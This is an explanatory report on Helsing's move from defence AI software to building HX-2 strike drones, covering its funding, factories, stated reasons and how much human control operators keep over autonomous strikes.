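# Helsing's move from defence AI software to building HX-2 strike drones

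## What kind of company did Helsing first say it was?

Helsing is a German defence company that Torsten Reil, Gundbert Scherf and Niklas Köhler founded in Munich in 2021. For most of its first four years, it presented itself as a software business that supplied artificial intelligence to improve aircraft, vehicles and weapons built by other firms. In December 2024 it unveiled the HX-2, an electric strike drone with a stated range of up to 100 km, which it designs and makes itself.

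A strike drone, or loitering munition, is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself when it hits its target. Unlike an ordinary shell or rocket, it can circle while its operator looks for a target. *Combat AI from Europe*, an account of a 2025 visit to Helsing's headquarters for the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, likens the company's drones to the American Switchblade. The main threat to such aircraft is electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to disrupt an enemy's equipment. Jamming can cut a drone off from satellite navigation, so that it loses its position, or from its operator. Crewed aircraft also use electronic warfare, because confusing an enemy's radar makes them harder to shoot down.

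Helsing calls its products "software-defined", meaning that their abilities come mainly from software that engineers can keep updating after delivery. At a press day covered in Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025), Reil and Scherf said that traditional arms makers start with a very complex platform (the industry's word for the aircraft, vehicle or ship) and add some software to support it. They wanted the reverse, with the intelligence in the sensors and software and a platform to support them. This approach didn't determine who should build the platform, and at first other companies always built it.

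### The founders

Reil, a computational biologist by training, came from the video games industry, where he had founded NaturalMotion. *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), a 20VC podcast interview, counts NaturalMotion among Britain's most successful games and technology start-ups. Scherf knew the customer, having been the partner in charge of aerospace and defence at the consultancy McKinsey and a special representative at the German defence ministry under Ursula von der Leyen. IMI, a German anti-militarist group that is critical of Helsing, adds that at the ministry he was responsible for building up the armed forces' new cyber and information branch. Köhler brought machine learning through his earlier deep-learning company, Hellsicht, which became part of Helsing.

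Scherf told Ukrinform that the founders already believed Europe's democracies were under attack when they first met in 2020. He also complained that Europeans discuss military AI only in terms of its risks, and he regards restraint without the ability to act as mere weakness.

### Software for other people's hardware

Helsing first pitched software for processing and presenting information. YPOG (2021), the law firm that advised Helsing on its first large funding round, described a platform that takes in data from several sensors, processes it on board the vehicle, and gives the crew a single picture of their surroundings. This was meant to make decisions faster and more accurate. Munich Startup's *Helsing*, from the same year, listed camera images and radar among the data and said the AI was meant only to help officers analyse the situation, not to identify military targets itself.

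In *Lessons from Ukraine*, a blog post from early 2023, Helsing observed that most countries had reacted to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 by ordering more tanks, guns and ammunition. It argued that Ukraine had held out through better information, because an army that sees and decides faster can beat a larger one. Its main example was GIS Arta, a program that takes a target's position from a drone or an observer and finds a weapon within reach, which the crew then fires. Helsing, which was itself selling military software, said this cut the time from sighting to strike from 20 minutes to less than one, and helped Ukrainian forces succeed in some places where the enemy outnumbered them 12 to 1.

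Helsing also concluded from the war that every digital measure provokes a countermeasure, so armies have to close gaps in days instead of years, on old equipment as well as new. It said software lets artillery hit more targets with fewer shells, even where jamming has knocked out satellite navigation. It also said new companies matter but succeed in partnership with established arms makers, because "deeptech alone cannot win wars". The post's slogan was that speed is the new mass. Helsing's later slogan, "precision mass", refers to accurate weapons cheap enough to make and use in large numbers, which is nearly the opposite emphasis.

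Helsing described itself in much the same way to the British when it opened its London headquarters in February 2023. It promised to invest more than £100 million in the UK over the next few years, largely in engineers and AI developers who would upgrade the country's legacy platforms, "as well as new systems" (Helsing, 2023). Nick Elliott, who ran the British business, said that software could radically improve both new and existing military equipment. In the standard company description at the end of the announcement, Helsing wrote that it worked with governments and "established hardware manufacturers".

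"Defence has become a software problem", Helsing wrote on an earlier version of its company page. It said it worked with governments and industry "to transform the capabilities of existing hardware assets". The later version, *Dedication To Mission*, keeps that sentence and adds that the company also works "to deploy our own software-defined hardware".

### Only democracies

From the beginning, Helsing also promised to serve countries that meet "the highest democratic standards", in the words of YPOG's 2021 announcement. Munich Startup reported this as a policy of selling only to liberal democracies.

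Helsing wrote that it had drawn up "quantitative and qualitative guidelines" for thinking about possible customer countries. It said that many decisions are straightforward and some need more context. It also said its internal ethics processes must be transparent and standardised, so that people can hold the company to account at the time and later. Staff attend regular ethics workshops to practise on particular cases, and the company wrote that ethics comes up in nearly every job interview.

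Helsing did not say which measures of democracy it uses, what score a country needs, or who decides when the scores and the context conflict. It also did not say what happens to software already delivered if a customer stops being a democracy. An outsider can therefore check whether a customer looks democratic, but not whether Helsing followed its own rules.

The policy also limits who can buy from Helsing, but not what Helsing can make. Helsing was therefore able to start making drones without changing the policy, and the passage on customers is identical in the two versions of the company page. So is the passage on human oversight, where Helsing noted that factors such as fatigue and screen design affect how well a person can check an AI.

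### How the business worked

The Eurofighter is a good example. Germany's air force was losing its electronic warfare aircraft, the Tornado ECR, and needed another plane for missions against enemy air defences. Helsing (2023) announced in June that the defence ministry had selected it and Saab Germany to upgrade 15 Eurofighters for the job. Saab, a Swedish arms and aircraft maker, provides the hardware, a sensor suite called Arexis, and Helsing provides the AI. The sensors gather radar data in flight, and the software analyses it on board and produces a countermeasure to the particular radar within milliseconds. Since those radars keep changing, much of the system's value comes from the software updates engineers can make throughout its life after delivery.

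Helsing therefore did not need an aircraft or sensor factory. The partners were to complete the upgrade by 2028, five years after their selection. That is not unusual for a fighter programme, but it was slow for a company that had been telling armies to adapt in days. In November 2025 Helsing (2025) announced a contract with Saab, worth a nine-figure sum in euros, to integrate the software into Arexis over the following three years.

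Other partnerships followed the same division of labour. In June 2022 the missile maker MBDA (2022) announced that it would integrate Helsing's AI into its future systems. That September the German tank and ammunition maker Rheinmetall (2022) agreed to develop software-based land systems with Helsing and retrofit existing ones, but the arrangement fell through in 2024. Helsing also had an early link with Airbus (Music Business Worldwide, *Daniel Ek poured €100m into Helsing AI last year*, 2022). In 2024 the two companies agreed to work on the AI for Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that Airbus wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. Helsing also took part in the "AI backbone" of the Future Combat Air System, a European programme for new combat aircraft. The German electronics group Rohde & Schwarz described the backbone as a common environment in which all the programme's partners can develop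 AI.

### Who paid for it

Helsing paid for its own research first and hoped to sell the result, whereas arms makers traditionally wait for a government to define what it wants and pay for the development. Scherf compared Helsing's approach to that of the vaccine makers in the pandemic, who began work before they had state contracts. Helsing's managers told Resilience Media that companies like theirs spend 30 to 40% on research and development, against around 3% at traditional firms. Helsing did take some public money. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (Bundestag, 2024), lists just under €4 million from the European Union in 2023 for a project to make different air combat systems work together. But investors took most of the risk, and a company run this way needs many of them.

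Munich Startup reported that Helsing raised its first €8.5 million in the spring of 2021, from backers who included two founders of the online fashion shop Zalando. In November 2021 Helsing raised €102.5 million, of which €100 million came from Prima Materia, the investment company of Spotify's co-founder Daniel Ek. Helsing was then worth a little over €400 million. Ek joined the board, and some musicians called for a boycott of Spotify.

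The next round, in September 2023, raised €209 million and was led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. Saab invested €75 million of that for a 5% stake, which implies that the company was worth about €1.5 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Amid AI funding surge, defense technology startup Helsing raises €209M* (2023) cites a reported valuation of the same amount before the new money. In July 2024 General Catalyst led a €450 million round at a valuation of roughly €5 billion. Helsing had then raised about €770 million in total and had not yet shown the public a drone of its own.

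The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), which advised General Catalyst, wrote that Helsing develops AI to modernise existing weapons systems, namely fighter jets, submarines and tanks. Ten months later another firm, POELLATH, which advised an existing investor, repeated the description almost exactly. By then it was out of date, because Helsing had been working on strike drones for Ukraine since late 2023. This looks like unrevised stock text, and it isn't evidence that the investors didn't know about the drones. Baker McKenzie (2024), counsel to Saab, wrote that the new money was for product development and research, with a particular focus on European sovereignty and NATO's eastern flank, a purpose broad enough to include drones.

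### How firm was "software only"?

The firmest statement by a founder is in the Rheinmetall announcement of September 2022, where Scherf called Helsing a new type of defence company, "focused purely on software and AI". A year later Saab described Helsing's "software-only approach". It was reasonable to conclude from these statements that Helsing did not make hardware.

Neither statement is a commitment, though. Scherf described what the company was doing in 2022, in a press release with a hardware maker that was presumably glad to hear its new partner was not a rival. The phrase "software-only" is Saab's. No public promise by Helsing never to build hardware or weapons has come to light, nor has a dated statement in which a founder ruled out either. Helsing changed its business, but it broke no known pledge by doing so.

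The "new systems" mentioned in the London announcement were probably other companies' systems, so the phrase is weak evidence that Helsing had always left open the possibility of making its own hardware. In the same text, Helsing described its partners as the hardware manufacturers, and it could write software for plenty of new equipment already on order or in design, including the Future Combat Air System.

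Helsing's software was for weapons well before the company had any drones. Its partnership with MBDA in June 2022 was about "software-defined effects", and in military language an effect is what a weapon does to its target. The blog post on Ukraine is largely about getting artillery to fire sooner and hit more often. The 2021 report in Munich Startup suggests a distinction between helping officers understand a battlefield and helping them strike. If there was such a distinction, Helsing had moved from the first to the second by the middle of 2022, with software alone.

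Later accounts of Helsing's early years differ. Resilience Media wrote in 2025 that Helsing had aimed to combine AI with mass production from the start. The company's texts from 2021 to 2023 don't support this, since they cover sensors, data and partners' platforms and do not mention factories of its own. Sraders (2025), in *Defence unicorn Helsing raises €600m led by Daniel Ek’s Prima Materia*, wrote instead that Helsing made only AI software until late 2024. The company's description of itself is a poor guide to what it made, because its German subsidiary still called itself an AI and software firm in June 2026, long after Helsing had begun producing its own drones, according to its entry in the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). Köhler's recollection fits the early documents best. He told Ukrinform that the work in the first days mainly involved integrating software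 into artillery, helicopters and other weapons that armies already had.

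## Why did Helsing start building its own drones?

Helsing's first work for Ukraine was software. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, it helped the Ukrainians automate part of their analysis of satellite radar images, and it later looked into making artillery more accurate. Its Ukrainian partners told it that they more urgently needed strike drones that could fly 40 to 100 km, beyond the range of ordinary artillery, and get through heavy jamming. Ukrinform dates this exchange to around the beginning of 2024, but in Bloomberg's *AI Startup Helsing Is Now Making Attack Drones For Europe*, from December 2024, Reil said that Helsing had begun working on drone production in late 2023.

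The public heard little about this for a year. Helsing reached an agreement with Ukraine's Ministry of Strategic Industries in February 2024, according to *Ukraine and Helsing expand AI co-operation development* (Rozouvan, 2025), a report for the defence publisher Janes. But in October 2024 Scherf was still telling POLITICO that defence was "turning more and more into a software problem", in an interview republished by AzVision as *Wars are won with code, says German military AI maker* (2024). He talked about the data that fighter jets, frigates and satellites produce, but not about drones made by Helsing. In a press release that autumn, Helsing called itself a key-technology and software company.

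By then Helsing had been working on drones for about a year and reportedly already had its first big drone contract. The descriptions were true but left out a large part of what the company was doing. Secrecy may partly explain the omission, since Helsing also refused to name its Ukrainian manufacturing partner, citing security.

### Two drones and two orders

That first contract was for the HF-1, a plywood strike drone. Helsing put its software into an existing flying-wing design from the Ukrainian manufacturer Terminal Autonomy. It also supplied the electronics, while the airframe came from Ukraine, according to *Germany sends more UAVs to Ukraine* (Rozouvan, 2025). The HF-1 was therefore still fairly close to Helsing's old business of improving other companies' hardware.

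Germany paid for 4,000 HF-1 drones. The contract dates from September 2024, according to a report in the German tabloid Bild, cited in the Kyiv Independent's *Germany to provide Ukraine with 4,000 AI-powered 'Mini-Taurus' drones, Bild reports*. The nickname refers to Germany's Taurus cruise missile, which is far larger and doesn't resemble the HF-1. Germany had sent 600 HF-1s by mid-January 2025, and by July Helsing had delivered 1,950, nearly half the order.

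Helsing unveiled the HX-2 on 2 December 2024 (Helsing, 2024). It is a different aircraft, with X-shaped wings and four electric motors, and Helsing designs and builds all of it. At a press day in July 2025, Simon Brünjes, who ran the company's drone sales, said it weighs 12 kg, including a 4 kg payload. Reports from the event differ on its performance. Ukrinform gives a range of up to 120 km and a top speed of 250 km/h, while Fiorenza, in *Ukraine conflict*, gives 100 km and "over 200 km/h", and notes that Helsing's website lists 220 km/h. One operator can fly several HX-2s as a swarm when they run with Altra, Helsing's software for combining reconnaissance data and directing drones and artillery.

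When Helsing launched the HX-2, it said the drone was "already in production", while Bloomberg reported that the company had not signed any contracts for it. Both can be true, because Helsing develops products with its investors' money before it has a buyer. Being in production also didn't mean that an army had approved the drone for use. Helsing said the "core technology" was already deployed in Ukraine, but this referred to the software, not the new aircraft.

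The first announced order came ten weeks later, on 13 February 2025, when Helsing (2025) said that it would make 6,000 HX-2s for Ukraine, following an earlier order for 4,000 HF-1s. Some accounts wrongly describe the earlier 4,000 as HX-2s too, including Breaking Defense's *Ukraine orders 6,000 loitering munitions from Germany's Helsing* (2025), which attributes the claim to a company spokesperson. Helsing's own French headline, which promised 6,000 "additional" HX-2s, probably added to the confusion. The company didn't name the foreign donor that was paying, but DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) later identified the German government as the funder of the HX-2s.

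Helsing announced that order for 6,000 drones at least five months before the customer had finished checking the design. In July 2025 Brünjes said the HX-2 was in Ukraine for its qualification, the testing a weapon must pass before an army accepts it, and would complete it within weeks.

### Factories

Helsing plans to spread its plants, which it calls "Resilience Factories", over several countries, so that each country can make its own weapons and Russia can't stop production by hitting a single site. The company announced the first plant, in southern Germany, together with the order for 6,000 HX-2s. It said the plant was operational and could initially make more than 1,000 a month.

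Five months later, Brünjes gave a lower figure, according to Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr is procuring HX-2 loitering munition, Helsing confirms*. The plant could make 450 drones a month, and Helsing could raise that to 1,000. The February figure therefore looks like what the plant could produce after further expansion. The Ukrainian order would take six months at 1,000 a month and more than a year at 450.

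Helsing planned more factories from the start. At the launch, a spokesperson said the company would also mass-produce the HX-2 in Britain as part of a £350 million investment, according to Rozouvan's *Helsing to mass-produce AI-enabled HX-2 UAV in UK*. In July 2025, Brünjes mentioned a second plant that would bring total output to 2,500 drones a month. A year later, Helsing chose West Virginia for its first American factory, where it plans to make over 2,000 a month, according to sUAS News' *Helsing Expands U.S. Market* (2026).

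### Do the stated reasons hold up?

Helsing gave several reasons of varying strength for the HX-2. More of them explain why a software company would work on drones than why it would build the aircraft itself.

Helsing evidently did not need its own aircraft to make a drone that resists jamming. Scherf said at the launch that electronic warfare had threatened soldiers' ability to act and that the HX-2 would restore it. The HX-2 resists jamming mostly through software. A program matches images from a downward-facing camera to a stored map, so the drone can work out its position without satellites. After the drone has locked onto a target, it can follow the target through jamming. The HF-1 ran the same software on a Ukrainian airframe, and Helsing said that Ukraine's government had certified it as resistant to satellite jamming.

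Building its own drones arguably makes it easier for Helsing to keep up with conditions at the front, which Brünjes said change about every two weeks. Some of the fixes presumably involve radios and other parts as well as code. The results so far are mixed. Helsing advertised the HX-2 as immune to electronic warfare, but a Ukrainian commander who flew it told DW that it was vulnerable, like most drones. Helsing replied that it was still adapting the drone to Russian jamming.

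The second argument was about defending NATO's eastern border. Köhler described large numbers of HX-2s as a "counter invasion shield", and Scherf said they would give NATO an edge through precision mass. At the press day, Helsing's managers said they expected the German army to use up to 2,000 such drones a day in a war with Russia, and thought it would take 60 days to build up production. Covering those 60 days would require up to 120,000 drones, or about 200,000 if Russia destroys many of the depots at the start.

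These estimates come from a company that wants to sell the drones, though its managers told Resilience Media that others had briefed them on the need. Even if the estimates are right, Helsing would need almost 17 years to build 200,000 drones at 1,000 a month, and nearly seven years with the second plant. Franz-Stefan Gady of the International Institute for Strategic Studies also doubted the military argument. He told Bloomberg that swarms still need many soldiers to operate them and are hard to coordinate, and he regarded them as an "auxiliary tool" for Ukraine.

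The shield was still not in place two years after the launch. In November 2026, Germany's firm orders for the HX-2 covered only its qualification, and it had not yet ordered series production, according to Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026). Höller (2026) reported in *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* that the procurement office expected the first deliveries before the end of the year.

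The HX-2 is cheap compared with Western missiles, but less so compared with Ukrainian drones. Helsing promised a much lower unit cost than "conventional systems", and The Economist's article *Could a German startup disrupt Europe’s arms industry* (2025) gave an expected price of around $30,000. That is a sixth of the price of a Javelin anti-tank missile, for 20 times the range. A Storm Shadow cruise missile, which flies 300 km, costs about $1 million. But Ukrainian manufacturers were already making very cheap drones with ranges in the low tens of kilometres, and Militarnyi's *Bloomberg summarizes the criticism of Helsing drones* recounts that a Ukrainian officer had complained about the price of even the plywood HF-1. Helsing's price makes sense for targets that are too far away for those drones and not valuable enough for a cruise missile.

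Scherf told Ukrinform that Europe had struggled for three years to produce more conventional weapons, even with factories working two or three shifts, because the physical parts are so complex. Helsing therefore simplified the hardware and relied on software for the difficult work. Reporters at the press day saw the resulting core frame, which takes about 45 minutes to assemble, not counting its motors or electronics.

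This is a sensible design principle, and a company can only apply it fully if it designs the hardware. But software can't replace the explosives in a strike drone's warhead. When Helsing agreed to develop HX-2 warheads with the explosives maker Eurenco, the two companies said that waits of 12 to 24 months for propellants and explosives had become normal, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing and Eurenco sign agreement to develop sovereign European warheads*. Makers of ordinary shells complain about the same delays. Helsing could therefore build airframes quickly and still have to wait for warheads.

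The remaining stated reason is urgency. "We don't have a lot of time," Reil told Bloomberg at the launch. At the press day, Scherf said users wanted new capabilities faster than Helsing could integrate them into existing systems, so building its own hardware became "a key part of our strategy". Of the stated reasons, this one best explains the change because it fits Helsing's own experience. The company was waiting until 2028 for its software to enter service on 15 Eurofighters.

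Slow integration with other companies' hardware only partly explains the move, because Helsing also wanted a better aircraft and control over how it was made. Working with a small Ukrainian drone maker, Helsing went from starting on drones to delivering HF-1s in about a year, and it had handed over nearly 2,000 of them while the HX-2 was still in qualification. Integration was much slower with big, old weapons programmes. If Helsing had cared only about speed, it could have kept putting its software into Ukrainian airframes.

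### Money, and the break with Rheinmetall

There is also a commercial explanation, which the founders didn't emphasise. Helsing's revenue in 2023 was €9.6 million, according to figures that the market-research site Sacra took from the company's German accounts, which may leave out some business abroad. In July 2024, investors valued the company at about €5 billion, some 500 times that revenue. At the expected price of $30,000 each, an order for 6,000 HX-2s would be worth $180 million.

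Software for other firms' weapons also depends on those firms' timetables. Scherf complained in The Economist's article that European defence budgets were "still 99% traditional weapon systems" from past procurement. He told Bloomberg that red tape had slowed sales to governments outside Ukraine, but that he thought the HX-2 was speeding them up. This is the nearest thing to direct evidence of a commercial motive, though it shows only that he expected the drone to help sales, not that Helsing built it for that reason. Scherf also said in July 2025 that Helsing was making no profit on the HX-2s for Ukraine. That doesn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company may supply its first customer at cost to win later ones.

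The end of the Rheinmetall partnership on land systems in 2024 is even harder to interpret. Rheinmetall went on to work with Auterion, which also makes drone software. The split can't have prompted Helsing to start building drones, because that work began in late 2023. Trouble between the partners may have begun earlier, or Rheinmetall may have disliked having a supplier that was turning into a competitor. Neither company has publicly given a reason that settles the question.

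Rheinmetall and Helsing later became competitors. Barton (2026) reported in *Rheinmetall and Boeing partner MQ-28 Ghost Bat for Germany* that by March 2026 Rheinmetall was offering Germany an uncrewed combat aircraft from Boeing, potentially against one from Helsing. The third candidate came from Airbus, another of Helsing's early partners, and the American company Kratos.

### The hardware that followed

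Helsing's aircraft in that contest is the CA-1 Europa. In June 2025 the company agreed to buy Grob Aircraft, a small Bavarian manufacturer, and it showed a prototype of the CA-1 only 14 weeks after completing the deal. Reil estimated that Helsing had already put hundreds of millions of euros into the CA-1 (Hitchcock, 2025, *Helsing Unveils CA-1 Europa, Its First AI-Powered Fighter Jet*). The company planned a first flight by 2027.

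Helsing was also making underwater gliders that listen for submarines. In October 2026 it added two interceptor missiles for shooting down fast attack drones, at under $100,000 a shot, according to *Helsing unveils interceptor missiles designed to chase Russia’s fast-flying Geran drones* (Sprenger, 2026). Köhler had already called the HX-2 only the first of a whole range of products in February 2025, and it clearly wasn't a one-off to meet a Ukrainian request.

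### Did Helsing reverse itself?

One reading is that Helsing abandoned its original idea and became an arms manufacturer. Hitchcock describes its move from a "software-only" company to strike drones and then to something close to a fighter jet. Helsing now has factories, supply chains and stocks of parts to manage, sells weapons by the unit, and competes with companies whose products it used to improve.

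Helsing prefers to describe itself as still a software company, with the airframe only carrying its software. Köhler said in February 2025 that the company solves hard problems in software instead of electronics, which keeps the hardware cheap. Helsing's *Software-defined assurance* (2024), a white paper published two weeks after the HX-2 launch, discusses how to approve one piece of software for use on many kinds of hardware. This description is partly marketing, but it also has a basis in engineering. Köhler told Resilience Media that the same program runs Helsing's AI models on a small drone and is used in the Eurofighter project.

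An older version of Helsing's company page called it a "native software company" and described its staff as software engineers, deep learning specialists and programme managers. A later version calls it a "software-native company" and adds the phrase "our own software-defined hardware". The change from "native software" to "software-native" is small, but it leaves room for hardware. The dates on the stored copies don't show when Helsing changed the wording, so we can't tell whether it did so before or after the HX-2.

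The continuity reading is persuasive about how Helsing designs its products but much weaker about its business. If the airframe were only a carrier for the software, Helsing would probably offer that software to other drone makers too. Bloomberg first reported that Helsing planned to do this with Altra, then corrected the story to say it had no such plan. The argument also depends on the software working, and Ukraine paused further HX-2 orders in January 2026 after tests in which, according to Bloomberg's sources, some of the AI components were missing (Kutielieva and Balachuk (2026), in *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems*).

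Helsing added an arms factory but never stopped selling software for other companies' aircraft, so "reversal" goes too far in one respect. It signed its contract with Saab for the Eurofighter's electronic warfare system almost a year after it unveiled the HX-2. In November 2026 it launched Clarity, a software product that competes with Maven, from the American company Palantir.

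## What does a person decide when an HX-2 attacks?

When Helsing unveiled the HX-2, Scherf promised that it would provide autonomy while keeping "full human control and oversight".

But the HX-2 flies, searches and dives without a pilot, so the promise depends on the few decisions people still make and how well they can make them.

### One attack on a tank

Köhler described the sequence at a press briefing. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* gives an English version of the report by hartpunkt, a German defence news site. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has spotted a tank. The HX-2 receives a target report with the tank's coordinates and a short description, and the operator orders the launch. The HX-2 flies to the area and looks for an object that matches the report. Once it finds one, the operator confirms that this is the right target, and the HX-2 then attacks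 by itself.

People decide whether the tank is worth attacking, whether to send a drone, and whether the object the drone has found is the tank. The software plans the route, picks out the object that fits the report, and works out how to hit it. Confirming the target matters most for Helsing's promise, because it is the only one of these human decisions made after the drone has reached the target. By then the tank may have moved, or a bus may have stopped beside it.

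A Ukrainian crew described the same division of work to DW. Its commander, call sign Black, said the crew normally flies towards targets that reconnaissance pilots point out, but that the HX-2 can also identify targets on its own. The drone can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed, so the operator has to judge that.

Köhler said the last three seconds determine whether the drone hits, because it has to correct for wind and the target's movement within milliseconds, when a person could hardly help. He also suggested that a future version might break off when a vehicle hides behind smoke, then attack again once the smoke clears. Civilians could arrive during the longer gap between approval and strike. UAS Vision's account does not mention a person confirming the strike again.

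### In the loop or on the loop?

A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person approves, but one with a human on the loop can act by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) adds weapons that are "off the loop", which nobody can guide or override after launch.

According to UAS Vision, Helsing sees the HX-2 as a weapon with an operator "on the loop", but the confirmation step it describes fits "in the loop". An earlier hartpunkt article, republished as Calibre Defence's *HX-2 strike drone in test with France, Germany and the UK*, uses "human-in-the-loop". According to Barone's *Helsing’s HX 2 simulator at Enforce Tac* (2026), Helsing's representatives at a security trade fair in Nuremberg also used that term. Meta-Defense (2025) wrote "in or on the loop". Both terms may be accurate, since an operator could supervise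 the flight and still have to approve the strike.

If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval will not attack, but one that the operator can only veto will. An operator might fail to respond because of tiredness or distraction, or because jamming has cut the link. Helsing built the HX-2 for places where jamming is normal, so a lost link is a real possibility.

The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without human intervention. The HX-2 does not meet that definition when it is used as in the attack on the tank, because a person intervenes after the software picks out an object and before it carries out the strike.

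Without a person's confirmation, the HX-2 would arguably be an autonomous weapon. A person would still have chosen the tank, but the software would determine which object on the ground was that tank, and the drone would strike it without anyone checking. In *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, a 2024 Ethics and Armed Forces interview about the Future Combat Air System, the retired German general Ansgar Rieks said that 100% automation is autonomy, while 98% is only a high degree of automation. By that measure, the confirmation is most of what keeps the HX-2 from being autonomous.

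### If the link fails

New Atlas' *Munitions carrying HX-2 "x-wing" AI strike drone* reported Helsing's claim at the launch that the drone could seek out, re-identify and engage targets without a signal, although a person always controlled "critical decisions". Rozouvan also took Helsing's claim that the drone was immune to electronic warfare to mean that it could still find and engage targets after losing contact with its operator. It was unclear whether approving the strike counted as a critical decision.

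Brünjes was clearer at the press day in July 2025, telling reporters that an HX-2 that loses contact returns to the last point where it had a link. Resilience Media adds that a person must then decide again whether to attack. But if the operator has already approved the target, the drone can complete the strike without a link, according to Ukrinform. Helsing has therefore said publicly what happens if the link fails before confirmation, at least for the drones it supplies to Ukraine.

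Asked whether the drone could find and strike a target without a signal, Brünjes said "Technically, yes," but added that Helsing was not implementing this for Ukrainian forces at the time. Calibre Defence also reported that Helsing could let the AI decide to engage, but left that decision to people for ethical reasons and because Western armed forces demand it. The limit is therefore a choice rather than a technical barrier, and because Helsing promises to keep updating its weapons after delivery, a later update could presumably remove it.

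Helsing has already gone further in a test. In 2025 its AI pilot, Centaur, flew a Saab Gripen E fighter against a second, human-piloted Gripen over the Baltic. Ukrinform reported that once the pilot on board had switched Centaur on, it made all the decisions about manoeuvring and engaging the target. A trial with a pilot in the cockpit is weak evidence of how Helsing would sell such software, but it does show that the company's technical ambitions go beyond the limits it has set for the HX-2 in Ukraine.

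Brünjes explained those limits by saying he had seen targets near the front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and he wanted a person to make the decision there. But he told Resilience Media that a full-scale war with Russia or China would be a different question, because a country could lose to an enemy that had no such scruples.

That exception is very large, because a war with Russia is what Helsing has in mind when it offers the HX-2 as a shield for NATO's eastern border. Civilians would be present in that war too, and NATO would be defending its own towns, as Ukraine is now. Brünjes's reasons for keeping a person in charge and for making an exception would both apply, and he did not say which should prevail.

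Even after a person has approved the strike, the drone has to stay with the right vehicle. Helsing's software finds the same target again by comparing the time and an object's direction of movement, coordinates and appearance, and Ukrinform gives its accuracy as 99.9%. Helsing expects the German army to use 2,000 drones a day in a war with Russia. If each had to find its target again once, and the accuracy figure held up in combat, about two a day would pick the wrong object. That may still be better than artillery, which Scherf described as firing almost blindly by comparison, according to osna.fm's *Kamikaze Drone Maker Helsing Calls for Europe to Arm NATO's Eastern Flank*.

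### One operator, many drones

Helsing says that Altra lets one person direct dozens of drones. Helsing's *Altra Recce-Strike Software Platform* explains that AI helps assign weapons to targets and presents the assignments to the operator, who can coordinate swarms of drones to strike at a chosen time. When Helsing agreed to connect Altra with command software from the Danish company Systematic, Rozouvan (2025) reported in *DSEI 2025* that Scherf wants "less operators and more drones". A Helsing product director said missions could be about ten times faster than when one operator flies one drone and reviews the images afterwards. Barone cautions that outsiders can't easily verify Helsing's related claim of a tenfold gain in force.

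At its stated cruising speed of 80 to 90 km/h, an HX-2 with a range of 100 km would have roughly 14 minutes of flight left after travelling 80 km to the target area. If 20 arrived together, a single operator would have around 40 seconds to check each target. That may be enough for a column of tanks in open country, but not for a road that civilians also use. If all the drones have to strike at once, the operator must approve some targets well before the attack, and the scene may change while those drones wait.

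Scherf told the magazine Der Spiegel, as relayed by osna.fm, that AI automates reconnaissance, so soldiers no longer have to go through images one by one and have more time for human decisions. He also denied that Helsing builds autonomous killing machines. AI probably does save time on each target, but an army can use that time to check targets more carefully or to fly more drones with fewer people. Scherf's stated aim for the Systematic partnership was to fly more drones with fewer people.

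In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) expect the mental demands on commanders to grow with the number and sophistication of the systems they command. They warn that armies may come to see the person as a bottleneck and feel pressure to reduce human input. They were writing about uncrewed aircraft that accompany crewed fighters, but the same pressure could arise with a swarm of HX-2s. They add that people may be unable to follow a swarm's "reasoning", which would make the swarm harder to supervise during an attack.

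### Is approval the same as control?

Helsing acknowledges that a person's approval may not be a good check. Its ethics page says that how well people scrutinise AI depends strongly on their mental workload, their fatigue, how reliable the AI seems and the design of the interface. Apparent reliability is a particular problem, because an operator whose software has been right a hundred times in a row has less reason to look hard at the next target, which may be the wrong one. Giving that operator more drones also adds to the workload.

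One of Helsing's solutions to these problems is a simulator for training HX-2 operators, which it showed at the Nuremberg trade fair. Barone writes that it can reproduce jamming and poor visibility, and that Helsing wants it to teach operators the system's limits and help them make decisions under pressure. Operators can also switch between highly assisted and more manual control. This sounds useful, but the most important evidence would be how often trained operators reject a wrong target when they are tired and busy, and no public figures on that have come to light.

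Testing the AI is also difficult. In its December 2024 white paper, Helsing conceded that many established ways of ensuring that software is reliable are difficult or impossible to apply to AI. It also said that nobody can test every interaction between connected systems, and proposed large-scale simulation instead. Köhler told reporters that calibrating a drone to fly accurately to its target takes 3,000 to 4,000 test flights, which would take years in the field. Such accuracy tests don't show whether an operator would notice that the drone was aiming at the wrong thing.

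Researchers and campaigners discuss this problem as one of "meaningful human control", a phrase Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. Wood agrees with critics that pressing a button to release a weapon isn't enough if the operator doesn't understand the machine or the situation. The US defence department requires, among other things, that trained operators can readily understand an autonomous weapon, see its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

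Wood nevertheless argues that people can meaningfully control a weapon without supervising it during the attack, by limiting beforehand what it may attack and the conditions in which they use it. Wood compares this to a thermostat, which remains under the control of the person who set it even if that person can't change it until the next morning. On this view, some strict definitions of meaningful human control are disguised bans on autonomous weapons.

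An HX-2 target report is a limit of this kind, since it specifies a place and a type of object. Wood's argument could therefore justify sending the drone after a reported tank without a later confirmation. But in the thermostat example, a visitor with a medical condition may fall ill because the room is too cold. Wood argues that the thermostat was under control and that the person who set it failed to think of the visitor. That helps to establish who is responsible, but it doesn't protect the visitor. The same problem arises with Brünjes's kindergartens, because a reason not to strike may only become apparent after launch, when a confirmation would give someone a chance to act on it.

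A soldier who chooses a particular tank and sends a drone after it may decide more than one who confirms a target that software proposed. Wood distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from those to which people hand over their judgement. Wood and colleagues place software that recommends targets closer to the second group, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. Black's account shows that the HX-2 can attack either a target that a person chose or one that software proposed, and Helsing's promise of full human control is more convincing in the first case.

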